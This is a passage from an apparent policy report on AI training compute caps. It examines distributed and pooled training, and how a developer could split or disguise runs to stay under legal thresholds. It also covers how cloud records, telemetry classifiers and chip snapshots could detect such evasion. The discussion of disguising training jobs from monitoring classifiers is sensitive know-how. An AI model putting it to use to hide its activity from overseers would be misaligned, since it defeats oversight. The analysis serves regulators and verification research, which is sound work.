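| Model | Where it trained | Compute | Average score | MMLU |
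|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10B | Internet | 6 × 10^22 | 57.7 | 32.7 |
| Consilience, 40B | Internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 49.0 | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| K2, 65B | One cluster | 5.5 × 10^23 | 69.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama 2, 70B | One cluster | 8.4 × 10^23 | 71.3 | 65.6 |

Covenant-72B roughly matches K2 and comes close to Llama 2, which was trained with 75 percent more compute. This does not show that pooling did not hurt performance, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Covenant-72B was trained on newer, better-filtered web text, with a final stage on selected material that included mathematics, code and instructions. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fully controlled. A fair test would train the same model on the same data in one cluster, which they did only at small scale. Training over the internet can also go badly. An early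 version of Consilience, trained with a different low-communication method, scored no better on MMLU than guessing would.

Still, the result shows what the small experiments could not, that separate parties with no shared data centre can train a model of this size and achieve an outcome in the same range as conventional training with similar compute.

### Copies that come and go

In the original DiLoCo, the sites still wait for one another at the end of each round, so one slow or broken site holds up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this constraint. Here, a central program called the syncer holds the shared weights. It collects updates from whichever sites are ready, waits briefly for stragglers, and sends the new weights back while the sites carry on training. If a site fails, it drops out and catches up later.

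Decoupled training with eight copies produced models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters that performed about as well as models from data-parallel training. In the longest comparison, both methods trained a model of 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using about 3 × 10^22 FLOP each. The decoupled model averaged 69.8 on text tests and 58.8 on image tests, while the data-parallel model averaged 70.1 and 58.7.

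Decoupling is mainly meant to improve reliability. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, data-parallel training did useful work 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for the decoupled version with eight copies. The failures were simulated, and the real experiments used chips in the thousands, so nobody has yet shown this improvement at the scale where it would matter most.

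Sites can also use different generations of chip, or join for only part of a run. One experiment began with four copies of the model and at times used as many as sixteen. This cut the training time by 38 percent for the same total compute and had no visible effect on quality.

Such a run has no fixed set of machines, and its parts start and end at different times, so a definition based on jobs or clusters does not fit it. Developers have good commercial reasons to train this way, so pooling, like staged training, is not by itself a sign of evasion. Counting the compute of a declared run should be fairly easy, though, because the syncer already tracks how many tokens each site has processed in order to give more weight to sites that have processed more.

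Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across sites, because most of the work is generating attempts, which sites can do with weights that are a few steps out of date. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, in which Prime Intellect further trained an existing 32-billion-parameter model on attempts from more than 800 machines. Generating the attempts took about four times as much compute as updating the weights, so a rule that counted only the updates would have missed around 80 percent of the total. The counting rule that Erben and colleagues apply to AlphaGo Zero's self-play would include the compute used to generate attempts.

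### Joining finished models

Combining models only after training requires the least communication but also provides the least benefit. The simplest method is to average their weights. This can work when the models started from the same checkpoint and their weights have not diverged far. Meta averaged the last few checkpoints of Llama 3.1 this way. Models that started from different random weights usually cannot be usefully averaged, because weights in the same position have different functions in each model.

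Even copies with a common start can drift too far apart for averaging to work well. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, compares training to walking downhill toward lower error. Two copies may go down neighbouring valleys, and the average of their positions can then lie on the ridge between them, where the error is higher. DiLoCo limits this problem by bringing the copies back together every few hundred steps. Douillard and colleagues say that a single exchange at the end of training works worse than regular exchanges.

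Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, tried a more elaborate method at Meta. They made three copies of Llama 2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and trained one on mathematics (201 billion tokens), one on computer code (210 billion) and one on Wikipedia (42 billion). The specialists improved in their own fields but forgot other things, as these test scores show:

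| Model | School mathematics | Writing code | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.7 | 12.8 | 58.5 |
| Mathematics expert | 39.5 | 25.0 | 37.1 |
| Code expert | 12.0 | 31.7 | 29.9 |
| Wikipedia expert | 11.7 | 11.0 | 57.2 |

The researchers then built a mixture-of-experts model from the three specialists and the original. In each layer they kept the four versions of the part that processes tokens one at a time, and added a small router that picks two of the four for every token. They averaged everything else, including attention. The parts had not been trained to work together, so the researchers trained the combined model on another 80 billion tokens.

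Sukhbaatar and colleagues report that the combined model was much better than the original at mathematics and code and kept the original's general knowledge. It also beat an earlier method, Branch-Train-Merge, on every task. Branch-Train-Merge keeps the experts as separate models and blends their predictions when someone asks a question, so it never produces one set of weights that a developer could train further.

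Joining experts thus gave one model a wider range of skills, but it did not make the separate runs equivalent to one large run with the same total compute. Each expert began with the same general knowledge and added a speciality, and the combined model needed joint training before it could use those specialities well. If the experts had all trained on similar text, they would have learned much the same things.

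The largest job in this project, training the code expert, took about 9 × 10^21 FLOP. The final weights took about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP in total, including Meta's original training of Llama 2 7B. A rule applied to each job separately would miss more than nine-tenths of that compute, while the total probably overstates how capable the model is.

As described earlier, the European Commission adds up the compute of merged models, while Erben and colleagues in some cases count only the largest. Experience with merging finished models gives some support to counting only the largest, but extending that rule to DiLoCo would be a serious mistake, because there the copies' compute adds up almost fully. The two cases are also hard to separate in law, because a developer can merge models, train each copy a little further and merge again, and after enough repetitions this is DiLoCo. Adding up the compute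 therefore seems the safer rule for a cap.

### Several developers, one model

A per-run cap is even weaker if the runs are split among several developers instead of all belonging to one company, because each developer can truthfully say that its own run was small.

At least 70 contributors took part in training Covenant-72B, but membership changed during the run, and each round had at most 20 contributors and 16.9 on average. The average contributor therefore supplied no more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP. That is below the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty would begin to require approval, although the whole run used almost fifty times that threshold. The treaty's hardware rule would have been more useful here, because eight B200s slightly exceed its limit of 16 H100-equivalents.

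The rule Casper and colleagues propose for formal collaborations would cover a consortium with a contract, but perhaps not strangers who join an open network. Participants in Covenant-72B, for example, did not need to know or trust one another. A validating program measured whether each update improved the model, chose which updates to include, and rewarded the contributors through a blockchain, a shared public record that no single party controls.

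The selection also complicates the compute count. An average of 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round, and about three in ten submissions did not go into the model. Counting only the compute that contributed to the final weights excludes those submissions, just as it excludes discarded experiments, and gives 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A count based on the hardware would be perhaps 40 percent higher.

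A cap could make the organiser of a joint run responsible for its total compute, as long as there is an organiser within reach of the law. It could also forbid anyone from further training weights whose total compute is already at the limit. That duty would be reasonable in a DiLoCo run, where every participant holds the full model and receives the combined result of each round, and so can tell that it is part of a larger run. It would be less reasonable for someone who trains and publishes a small expert model that a stranger then merges with nine others. In that case the responsibility belongs with whoever merges the models. Some networks split a single model among their members so that none of them has all of it, and Pluralis Research has trained a model of 8 billion parameters this way. A participant in such a network might have to rely on the organiser to know the total compute.

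Epoch AI found that the largest internet runs up to the end of 2025 had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest conventional ones. Internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs, but Epoch AI doubts that this pace can last long enough for them to catch up this decade. It cites Folding@home, a project that simulated proteins on donated computers, as a guide to what volunteers can achieve. At its peak speed, Folding@home could have completed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

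The gap to the frontier matters for Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, but it would not protect a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The Covenant-72B run appears to have lasted roughly 80 days, based on the published batch sizes and round times. At that rate, the same participants would have passed 10^24 FLOP in less than six months.

### What it might cost to pass a threshold

Covenant-72B was an open project with no need to avoid attention. Rahman estimated how much a determined developer would have to spend to reach various thresholds using unregistered sites, each below the treaty's hardware limit. The estimates cover only the purchase of hardware and allow up to about two years for training. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where researchers also drafted the treaty.

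Rahman's targets are in quality-adjusted compute, the amount that a well-proportioned run in one cluster would need to produce an equally good model. To calculate it, he makes two deductions from the operations performed. He first subtracts what the run loses because its sites communicate slowly, which gives the compute that a single cluster would need for the same training. He then adjusts for the limited memory of small sites, which restricts the size of the model, so that a developer with a great deal of compute ends up training a model that is too small on far too much text.

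| Target | Hardware cost | Operations performed | Equivalent in one cluster | Quality-adjusted compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.6 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 FLOP | $31 million | 2.7 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^25 |

About 78 percent of the operations contribute to the model's quality at the lowest target, 23 percent at the middle one and 8 percent at the highest. From the first row to the last, the cost rises by a factor of about 2,400, but the quality-adjusted compute rises by a factor of only 16. The $3.8 billion would buy a model about as good as one from a conventional run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is less compute than it took to train Llama 3.1 405B.

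The legal thresholds are set in operations performed, so by Rahman's numbers a developer would cross 10^25 or 10^26 well before finishing the run he describes, and could do so with less hardware. But if the rule is meant to limit capability, the last column is the relevant one, and it suggests that pooling many small sites is a very poor way to build a frontier model.

These estimates depend on extrapolation. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, and his largest cases involve up to 250 times as many copies. He chose mostly cautious values, but he also assumed that the developer has enough fresh text for even the largest run, which would need tens of trillions of tokens. He cites Covenant-72B as confirmation of his model. It supports his assumptions about communication and compression, but it is weaker evidence about quality,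 because the comparison with Llama 2 is loose, and it provides no evidence about runs with hundreds or thousands of copies. Rahman considers it well established that pooled training can cross the thresholds, but he considers the exact values at the top of the range very uncertain. He also assesses possible countermeasures, including chip registers, which belong with the discussion of hardware limits.

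His estimate for 10^24 FLOP is by far the most credible, since it requires only about three times as many operations as Covenant-72B and very few copies. The estimate for 10^26 goes about 500 times beyond that run. Pooling could therefore defeat the strictest proposed cap most cheaply, and the evidence is also best for that cap.

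## Detecting split runs from cloud records

A developer that chains or pools runs on rented chips leaves a record of each run with the company that owns the chips. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that regulators use these records. Much as airlines check who is boarding and banks watch for money laundering, cloud companies would identify their largest customers, keep data about each large job, check customers' statements against that data, and report to a regulator, either routinely or when they suspect a violation. They could also cut off customers who broke the rules.

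### What cloud companies already know

Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and interviewed six providers. They found that companies already collect most of what a regulator would need, for billing and maintenance:

| Record | Do companies collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
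| Chips rented and hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Yes | Only by altering the job, probably with a loss of performance |
| Activity of each chip | Some do | Only by altering the job, probably with a loss of performance |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Companies normally cannot see these |

The most useful record for enforcing a cap is the number of chips and hours used, because a customer cannot hide them from the company that bills for them. The hardware formula converts these figures into an estimate of total FLOP. This is an upper limit for any single run, since the customer may have used the same hours to train many small models or to run finished ones. The estimate also depends on the assumed utilisation. If the company assumed that H100s ran at peak speed, it would overestimate the compute of a run at Meta's actual speed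 by a factor of about 2.5.

Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to track each customer's speed in FLOP/s as well as total FLOP. Suppose a developer trains for a month with one cloud company and then continues from the checkpoint with another. Neither company's total exceeds the cap, but each can see that the customer is computing fast enough to exceed it soon. In a related proposal by Egan and Heim, summarised in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), companies would count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a threshold, without looking at code or data.

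The warnings would have to come quickly. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies add up each customer's FLOP and report the totals twice a year to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency. That may be often enough for the proposal's purpose, which is to limit what restricted customers can rent. But in the chain of eleven runs under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, each run would last about four weeks on 1,000 H100s at Meta's speed per chip, so a developer could finish six of them before the first report was due.

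### How far the comparison with banks goes

Banks look for series of payments that stay just below the reporting limit, and a cloud company could look for series of training jobs that stay just below the compute cap. The cloud company would have an advantage over banks, because far fewer companies can host a very large training run than can accept a deposit. The parts of a split run also have to pass weights to one another, and an investigator could trace those transfers.

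In other respects cloud companies are worse placed than banks. A bank knows the exact amount of every payment, while a cloud company has to estimate a training job's FLOP. Ordinary developers routinely train in stages, so a series of training jobs is much weaker evidence of evasion than a series of deposits just under the reporting limit. Banks also work within international rules against money laundering, which the Financial Action Task Force coordinates. Heim and colleagues suggest a similar body for compute but doubt that countries would support it as readily. Most governments want to stop organised crime, but some might see lax AI rules as a way to attract investment.

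### Adding up a customer's jobs

Seferis and Fist worked the idea out as a pair of algorithms, which rest on five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
2. These companies can record the main technical data about each job without violating customers' privacy.
3. They can verify who their customers are.
4. They can report large jobs to one another or to a central regulator, using identifiers in place of names.
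5. Developers want to finish training within about 18 months. If detection forces them to take three years or more, it has succeeded.

In the first algorithm, a cloud company classifies each job by comparing its total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers with a threshold for each. A job counts as "training" if all three reach their thresholds or if the customer declares it as training. Otherwise, it is "potentially training" if one or two do, and "non-training" if none does. The thresholds are set low because small jobs can add up. For a legal limit of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10^24 for a single job. By the same ratio, a cap of 10^24 would need a threshold of 10^22.

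A large weather simulation would also be classified as "potentially training", so this is in effect a filter for big jobs. Seferis and Fist accept these false positives because they would rather inspect some customers needlessly than miss a dangerous run.

The second algorithm takes one customer and the jobs that may be training. For every period, it calculates three totals:

1. The operations of jobs that ran one after another.
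2. The operations of jobs that ran in parallel, if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
3. The operations of both kinds together.

If any total reaches the legal limit, or if the combined speed reaches a threshold R, the customer goes on a list for inspection. Seferis and Fist would set R so low that nobody below it could reach the limit in less than three or four years. For a limit of C operations and a period of T seconds,

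R = C / T

With a cap of 10^24 FLOP and three years, R is about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is the output of 26 H100s at Meta's speed. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, reaching R would take 2,600 H100s.

### The eleven-run chain as a test

Suppose the developer of the eleven-run chain rents 1,000 H100s in its own name. Each run is legal on its own, so the developer can openly declare it as training. The developer goes on the inspection list during the first run under the speed test, because 1,000 H100s compute almost 40 times faster than R. The second run brings the total to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice the cap. If the developer has scheduled that run in advance, the total exceeds the cap before the run begins.

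As written, however, the algorithm covers only jobs that are running or scheduled. If a developer submits each job after the previous one ends, no two of its jobs are on the list at the same time, so their compute is never added together. To catch the chain, a cloud company would have to keep finished jobs on the list for as long as someone might resume training from their weights, which could be years.

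False alarms are a bigger problem, because the algorithm adds up sequential jobs even if they are unrelated. A company that trained three unrelated models with 4 × 10^23 FLOP each would go on the list, although a per-run cap allows this. Seferis and Fist require evidence of a connection between parallel jobs, and it would make sense to look for one between sequential jobs too. In the eleven-run chain, each run has to pass a checkpoint of about 3.6 terabytes to the next. But large datasets also move between jobs, and a cloud company that cannot look inside a file may not be able to tell a checkpoint from a dataset.

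The speed test is even less selective. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it would list any customer using more than about 26 H100s, including one that only runs finished models. Seferis and Fist had a limit of 10^26 FLOP in mind and expected to deal with a few very large companies. Under a stricter cap, their method would produce a long list of customers to question, but it could not show whether a customer had trained one model or many, which depends on the weights each run started from.

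### Disguise and delay

Seferis and Fist claim that a developer can disguise a training job only by adding activity to it. The developer can run other work alongside the training, but the training still needs the same operations, speed and bandwidth, so a job above the thresholds stays above them.

This is right about total operations, as long as the model, data and method stay the same, but less convincing about the other two measures. A developer can train more slowly, and low-communication training greatly reduces the bandwidth needed between groups of chips. The classification algorithm still works in these cases because it labels any job with a large enough total "potentially training". But this means low bandwidth is no reason to clear a customer. The claim also does not cover the inspection that follows, when extra activity could mislead the inspector who has to decide whether a suspicious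 job really was training.

They also claim that splitting a job in time does not help, because each part runs as fast as the whole. This is true for the speed test. A developer that stayed below R would need three years to reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP and about 31 years to complete the eleven-run chain.

Seferis and Fist consider a delay of three years safe because the state of the art will have moved on by then. Under an effective cap, however, larger runs will not have advanced it, so a developer that slowly passed the cap could end up with the most capable new model in the world. The speed test therefore gives less protection under a prohibition than under a reporting rule, and detection depends more on keeping complete totals over many years.

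### Parallel jobs that hardly communicate

Seferis and Fist concede that their algorithm would fail if a developer could train the parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end, because it adds up parallel jobs only if they exchange data. Their example is separately trained experts, though this method does not match one large run with the same total compute.

They expect to detect ordinary low-communication training. Even a thousandth of the usual traffic is a lot of data for a frontier model, the exchanges come at regular intervals, and a training job normally has no reason to send data to the outside world. They also doubted that such methods would work at scale, because the experiments they cite used models of at most a billion parameters.

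Covenant-72B has since weakened this argument. Its participants exchanged compressed updates every 30 steps, so each sent about 4,400 times less data than if they had sent a full update after every step. Each still sent roughly 2 gigabytes about every 20 minutes. An inspector who already suspected a particular job might notice this traffic, but it could fall below a threshold based on conventional training.

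*Distributed and Decentralised Training* is therefore more pessimistic than Seferis and Fist. It finds that low-communication methods make it much more feasible to split a run across cloud companies. The companies might detect this from the volume of data and the addresses it goes to, but that would be difficult unless they shared information, and developers could probably mask the pattern. The more pessimistic view seems better, given how far these methods have come. A regulator could respond by adding up all of a customer's parallel jobs, whether or not they communicate. That would catch a run split among one customer's jobs, but it would cause still more false alarms.

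Seferis and Fist did not run either algorithm on real cloud records. They conclude from their assumptions that detection is likely feasible, and they note that public datasets of cloud jobs do not represent frontier training. It is therefore unknown how many split runs the method would miss and how many lawful customers it would list.

### How well outside signals reveal training

Researchers have tested one part of such a scheme, workload classification, which means judging from outside signals whether a job is training, inference or something else. Classification matters when a developer claims that its chips were only running finished models, and it could help clear the many customers for whom that is true. It is not needed to detect a chain of openly declared training runs.

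Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished between jobs from ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy, in a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs from a university computing centre. Nobody in that dataset was trying to hide anything. Heim and colleagues also warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested disguised jobs as well. They carried out 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work such as scientific computing and video processing, totalling about 117 chip-hours on nine models of NVIDIA chip. Once a second, they recorded nine readings that the chips already provide, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision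 trees, to recognise training from these readings without access to weights, data or code.

The method relies on the fact that training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it, because training adds a backward pass. A developer can spread that energy use over time or train less, but it cannot update the weights without doing the computation.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari alternately devised disguises and retrained the classifier to recognise them. They also tested it on each kind of disguise after training it only on the others, to imitate a developer who invents a new one.

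| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All jobs together | 98.2 percent classified correctly |
| Jobs that were not training | 3.06 percent wrongly identified as training |
| Training disguised in an unfamiliar way, on several chips | At least 99.6 percent detected |
| Hardest unfamiliar disguises, by an evader who had studied an earlier version of the classifier | 43 to 87 percent detected |

The high rate for several chips is encouraging, since a large run needs many. But the largest machines in the experiment had eight chips, while a run that approached a cap of 10^24 FLOP in a month would use about 1,000. The same two people invented both the disguises and the defences, and a company with a lot of money at stake might find better disguises. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that classification becomes less accurate when a developer spreads training across several cloud companies.

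A false alarm rate of 3 percent can also mean that most alarms are false. If a cloud company checks 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training, the classifier would correctly identify about 99 of these and wrongly identify about 300 others, so three out of four alarms would be false. The real share of false alarms might be lower, because Rahman and Tajdari measured errors over 30-second periods, and a company could watch a job for weeks. Watching longer would not help with a lawful job that resembles training throughout.

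A cap also requires an estimate of how much training took place. In another experiment from 2026, a researcher measured the power draw, memory activity and data traffic of two V100 chips while they trained small language models in 88 configurations. The researcher calibrated a formula on two-thirds of the configurations and tested it on the rest, repeating this with 200 random splits. The median error was 15.1 percent with all three signals and 12.9 percent with power alone. A small neural network lowered the error to 10.4 percent.

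The researcher then altered the training jobs to make the estimates too low. The most effective approach raised the median error to about 25 percent, and the worst estimate was 41 percent below the true figure. The neural network had been the most accurate on unaltered jobs, but its estimates were the easiest to distort. A customer could also make the monitoring program count one job as four, which is another reason to judge customers by their total compute rather than by individual jobs.

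With the worst error, an estimate 41 percent too low, a run of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP would appear to meet a cap of 10^24. The same error matters much less for a long chain, because even if every run in the eleven-run chain were underestimated by that much, the total would still be about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, six times the cap. Adding up runs thus makes a rough estimate more useful, though tests on two old chips running small models are weak evidence of what would happen in a data centre.

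These measurements all rely on readings that software collects from the chips. A cloud company can protect those readings to some extent from a customer who rents its machines. But *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) points out that if the suspect owns the machines, the readings pass through software the suspect controls. Its alternative is a probe, owned by the verifier, that measures the current flowing to the chip. The study considers only one chip, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) likewise reports measurements from one H200, a successor to the H100.

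### Several names, companies and countries

Seferis and Fist's algorithm starts from a customer's identity. If a developer divides its runs among accounts or shell companies that nobody connects, the total for each can stay below the cap. Names and addresses are also the easiest records for customers to falsify. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend the checks that banks apply to risky clients, including identifying the beneficial owner, the person or firm that ultimately controls the customer. These checks are practical for a few dozen large customers but expensive for thousands of small ones.

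Developers can also spread runs over several cloud companies. To add up the compute, the companies would have to share records or send them to one regulator, and all use the same identifier for a given customer. Heim and colleagues note that the records are commercially sensitive and that sharing them among competitors may raise antitrust problems. They are somewhat less worried about frontier runs because these are so large. If a threshold lies just above current models, and the next generation needs ten times as much compute, a developer would have to find more than ten companies with enough capacity. This argument does not apply to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, because cloud companies often rent out enough chips for a run of that size, and a chain needs only one company at a time.

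Borders make sharing harder still. Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need to enforce its law abroad or get other governments to cooperate. Governments may also be reluctant to let foreign companies report on their citizens. The EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Heim and colleagues suggest that a cloud company could report to the government of the country where the customer is based, and that government would pass on some of the information. Erben and colleagues also suggest a voluntary option, in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to prove their compliance. This would help honest developers but would not uncover a hidden run.

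*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) reports that some critics consider identity checks for cloud customers incompatible with privacy law. Heim and colleagues answer that their scheme concerns a small number of corporations, while laws such as the EU's data protection regulation mainly protect individuals. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly finds that checks are less intrusive for training, which involves a few large customers with long jobs, than for everyday use of models. This defence weakens as the cap falls and the checks reach universities, small firms and individual researchers. Detailed measurements of a chip's activity may also reveal something about a customer's work.

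The U.S. government largely lacks the legal authority for such a scheme. Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, would have required cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report their largest training runs, but it relied on emergency powers over dealings with foreigners. Even while the order was in force, Heim and colleagues found no explicit power to make a cloud company stop a foreign customer from training a dangerous model. They expected supervising domestic customers in this way to require new legislation.

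### Developers that own their chips

Several of the largest AI developers, including Google and Meta, train models in their own data centres, and others have close financial ties to the cloud companies they use. In both cases, the company that keeps the records benefits from the run it is supposed to report. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of its chips, but acknowledge that cloud providers and developers have a strong incentive to collude. They suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and rules to keep cloud companies independent of their customers.

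A developer that secretly buys its own hardware doesn't appear in any cloud company's records. Rahman thinks financial investigators could find it by auditing organisations suspected of undeclared purchases, much as they find people who split bank transactions. He estimates that secretly training a model on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B under the draft treaty's limits would take about $441 million in hardware, plus buildings and staff. Spending that much is hard to conceal, but many companies could spend the $1.6 million he estimates for a run of 10^24 FLOP without attracting attention.

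## Proving how much compute a declared run used and where it began

Cloud records do not show which weights a run started from, so an inspector cannot use them to tell a chain from a series of unrelated runs. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that would let an inspector tell them apart on both owned and rented chips. The chips would keep traces of the models they train, and the developer would have to account for every trace an inspector finds.

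### Snapshots and training transcripts

The scheme works in six steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) copies the part of the model in the chip's memory. It also computes a hash of the copy, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one number in the copy changes. The developer stores the copy, and the chip stores the hash.
2. For every run, the developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the data in the order the model saw them, the settings, and checkpoints saved along the way.
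3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of who owns which chips. They confirm each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer produces the matching snapshot and the transcript of the run it came from.
5. The verifier recomputes some stretches of the transcript to check that the declared training really leads from one checkpoint to the next, and to the snapshot.
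6. If the transcript is genuine, the verifier can work out the run's total compute from the size of the model and the amount of data.

The snapshots can be rare. In Shavit's example, each chip takes one every ten days on average. Each snapshot contains only a slice of a large model, but even a slice has millions of numbers. It should be extremely hard to find a second plausible training history that would produce the same numbers.

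Developers would need transcripts for small runs too, because a verifier cannot tell from a snapshot alone how large a run it came from. They would also want to keep their data and weights secret. Shavit therefore suggests running the checks on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides have secured and cut off from outside networks. The developer first gives the verifier only hashes of the transcript. It then loads the transcript itself into the cluster, which confirms that the files match the hashes, runs the checks and reports only whether the transcript passed.

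### Checking where a run began

A developer can submit an accurate transcript of every run and still hide a chain. In Shavit's example, the developer reports one long run as many short ones, each starting where the previous one ended. He would prevent this by requiring every run to start from weights that a public random number generator produces from a short number, called a seed. The developer declares the seed, and the verifier runs the generator and compares the result with the declared starting weights. This check takes almost no computation, so the verifier can do it for every run.

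Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the second run in the chain of eleven described earlier starts from the final weights of the first, which no seed will produce. A 32-bit seed allows only about 4.3 billion different starting points, a negligible fraction of the possible settings of a large model's weights. If the developer declares a false seed, the first stretch of training from that seed will not lead to the next checkpoint. Failing to explain the starting weights is itself a violation. The developer's only honest option is to declare the first run, and a cumulative count then includes both.

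Taken literally, Shavit's rule would also forbid fine-tuning and the staged training that nearly all developers do. A cap could also allow runs to start from a checkpoint whose hash matches the end of another verified transcript. The earlier run's compute would count toward the new run's total, so it would no longer matter where one run ends and the next begins. Older open models have no such transcripts, so regulators would have to list their hashes with an agreed compute total for each.

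The same check should expose undeclared pooling. If a verifier recomputed a stretch of low-communication training from one site's data alone, the resulting weights would differ from those the developer reported, because the updates from the other sites would be missing. To make the transcript reproduce the reported weights, the developer would have to include those updates, and the verifier could then ask for the other sites' transcripts.

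### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not need to visit every chip, because a large run leaves snapshots on many of them. If a run used a share q of the chips and each of those holds evidence, a random sample of n chips misses them all with probability (1 − q)^n. For a 90 percent chance of including at least one, the sample must be

n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − q)

Suppose a developer with 10,000 chips trains a model for 10^24 FLOP beyond the cap within 30 days. Only the training beyond the cap counts, because a snapshot from before the cap was reached could have come from a lawful run. At 10^15 FLOP/s, one chip performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 30 days, so the extra training occupies about 386 chips, or 3.9 percent of the total. Inspectors would then need to sample about 60 chips.

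Shavit's formula also allows for chips that happened not to take a snapshot. If a chip takes f snapshots a day on average, the probability that it takes at least one in t days is 1 − e^(−ft). For a chance p of detection, and a run that lasts for one inspection period of t days, the sample becomes

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q(1 − e^(−ft)))

With one snapshot every ten days, about 95 percent of the chips in the run will have at least one after 30 days, and the sample rises slightly:

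| How the developer runs the extra training | Share of each owner's chips | Sample if every chip has evidence | Sample by Shavit's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the 10,000 chips of one owner | 3.9% | 59 | 62 |
| Spread over ten owners with 10,000 chips each | 0.39% | 596 | 627 |

The second row gives the sample needed if inspectors visit only one owner. If they treat all ten owners as one pool of 100,000 chips, as Shavit recommends, 627 inspections are enough, or about 63 per owner. Spreading a run over many owners therefore helps a developer only if some of those owners escape inspection.

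These numbers are close to those in Shavit's table. For a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP among 100,000 chips, which is almost the same share, the table gives 771 inspections a year, or about 63 a month, and the formula gives about 758 a year. The table seems to use a simplified version of the formula that is accurate when a run occupies a small share of the chips but overstates the sample when the share is large. For a run the size of Google's PaLM among only 1,000 chips, the table gives 29 inspections a year and the formula about 10.

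The estimate is cautious because its assumed speed of 10^15 FLOP/s is close to an H100's peak. At the speed Meta achieved, the extra training would occupy about 965 chips, and a sample of 24 would be enough. A developer gains little by using fewer chips for longer, because inspectors return every month. Shavit calculates that doing so lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent, and that using more chips for a shorter time raises it.

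A chain is easier to catch than a single run slightly over the cap. If the developer of the eleven-run chain uses 1,000 of its 10,000 chips for the chain, every snapshot taken from those chips from the second run onwards contains weights already trained in an earlier run. A monthly sample of 62 chips would have a better than 99 percent chance of including one of those snapshots by the end of the second run. To catch the chain, the verifier would still have to recognise a false transcript.

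Inspecting the whole world's chips would take far more work. Shavit estimates that catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP anywhere among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Catching a run of 10^24 FLOP would take ten times as many inspections and inspectors.

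The scheme also depends on firmware that does not yet exist. In 2023, hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, and many lacked the necessary security features. The firmware would have to find the model's weights in memory and distinguish training from other work, such as climate modelling. Until someone solves this, Shavit would exempt some chips, and a developer could use the exempt chips for training.

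### Recomputing part of a run

Shavit took the idea of recomputing stretches of training from proof of learning, a 2021 method for showing who trained a model. A proof of learning only has to stop a thief who wants to claim a model for less than it cost to train. A developer evading a cap knows the model's real history and may be willing to spend more on a false transcript than it spent on the original run.

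Recomputing an entire run would double its cost, so the verifier recomputes a random sample of the stretches between checkpoints. Take a model with 300 billion parameters, whose checkpoints are about 3.6 terabytes each, and suppose the developer has falsified 5 percent of the stretches. For a 90 percent chance of including a false one, the cost depends on how often the developer saved a checkpoint:

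| Stretches in the transcript | Storage | Stretches to recompute | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 360 terabytes | 37 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 36 petabytes | 45 | 0.45% |

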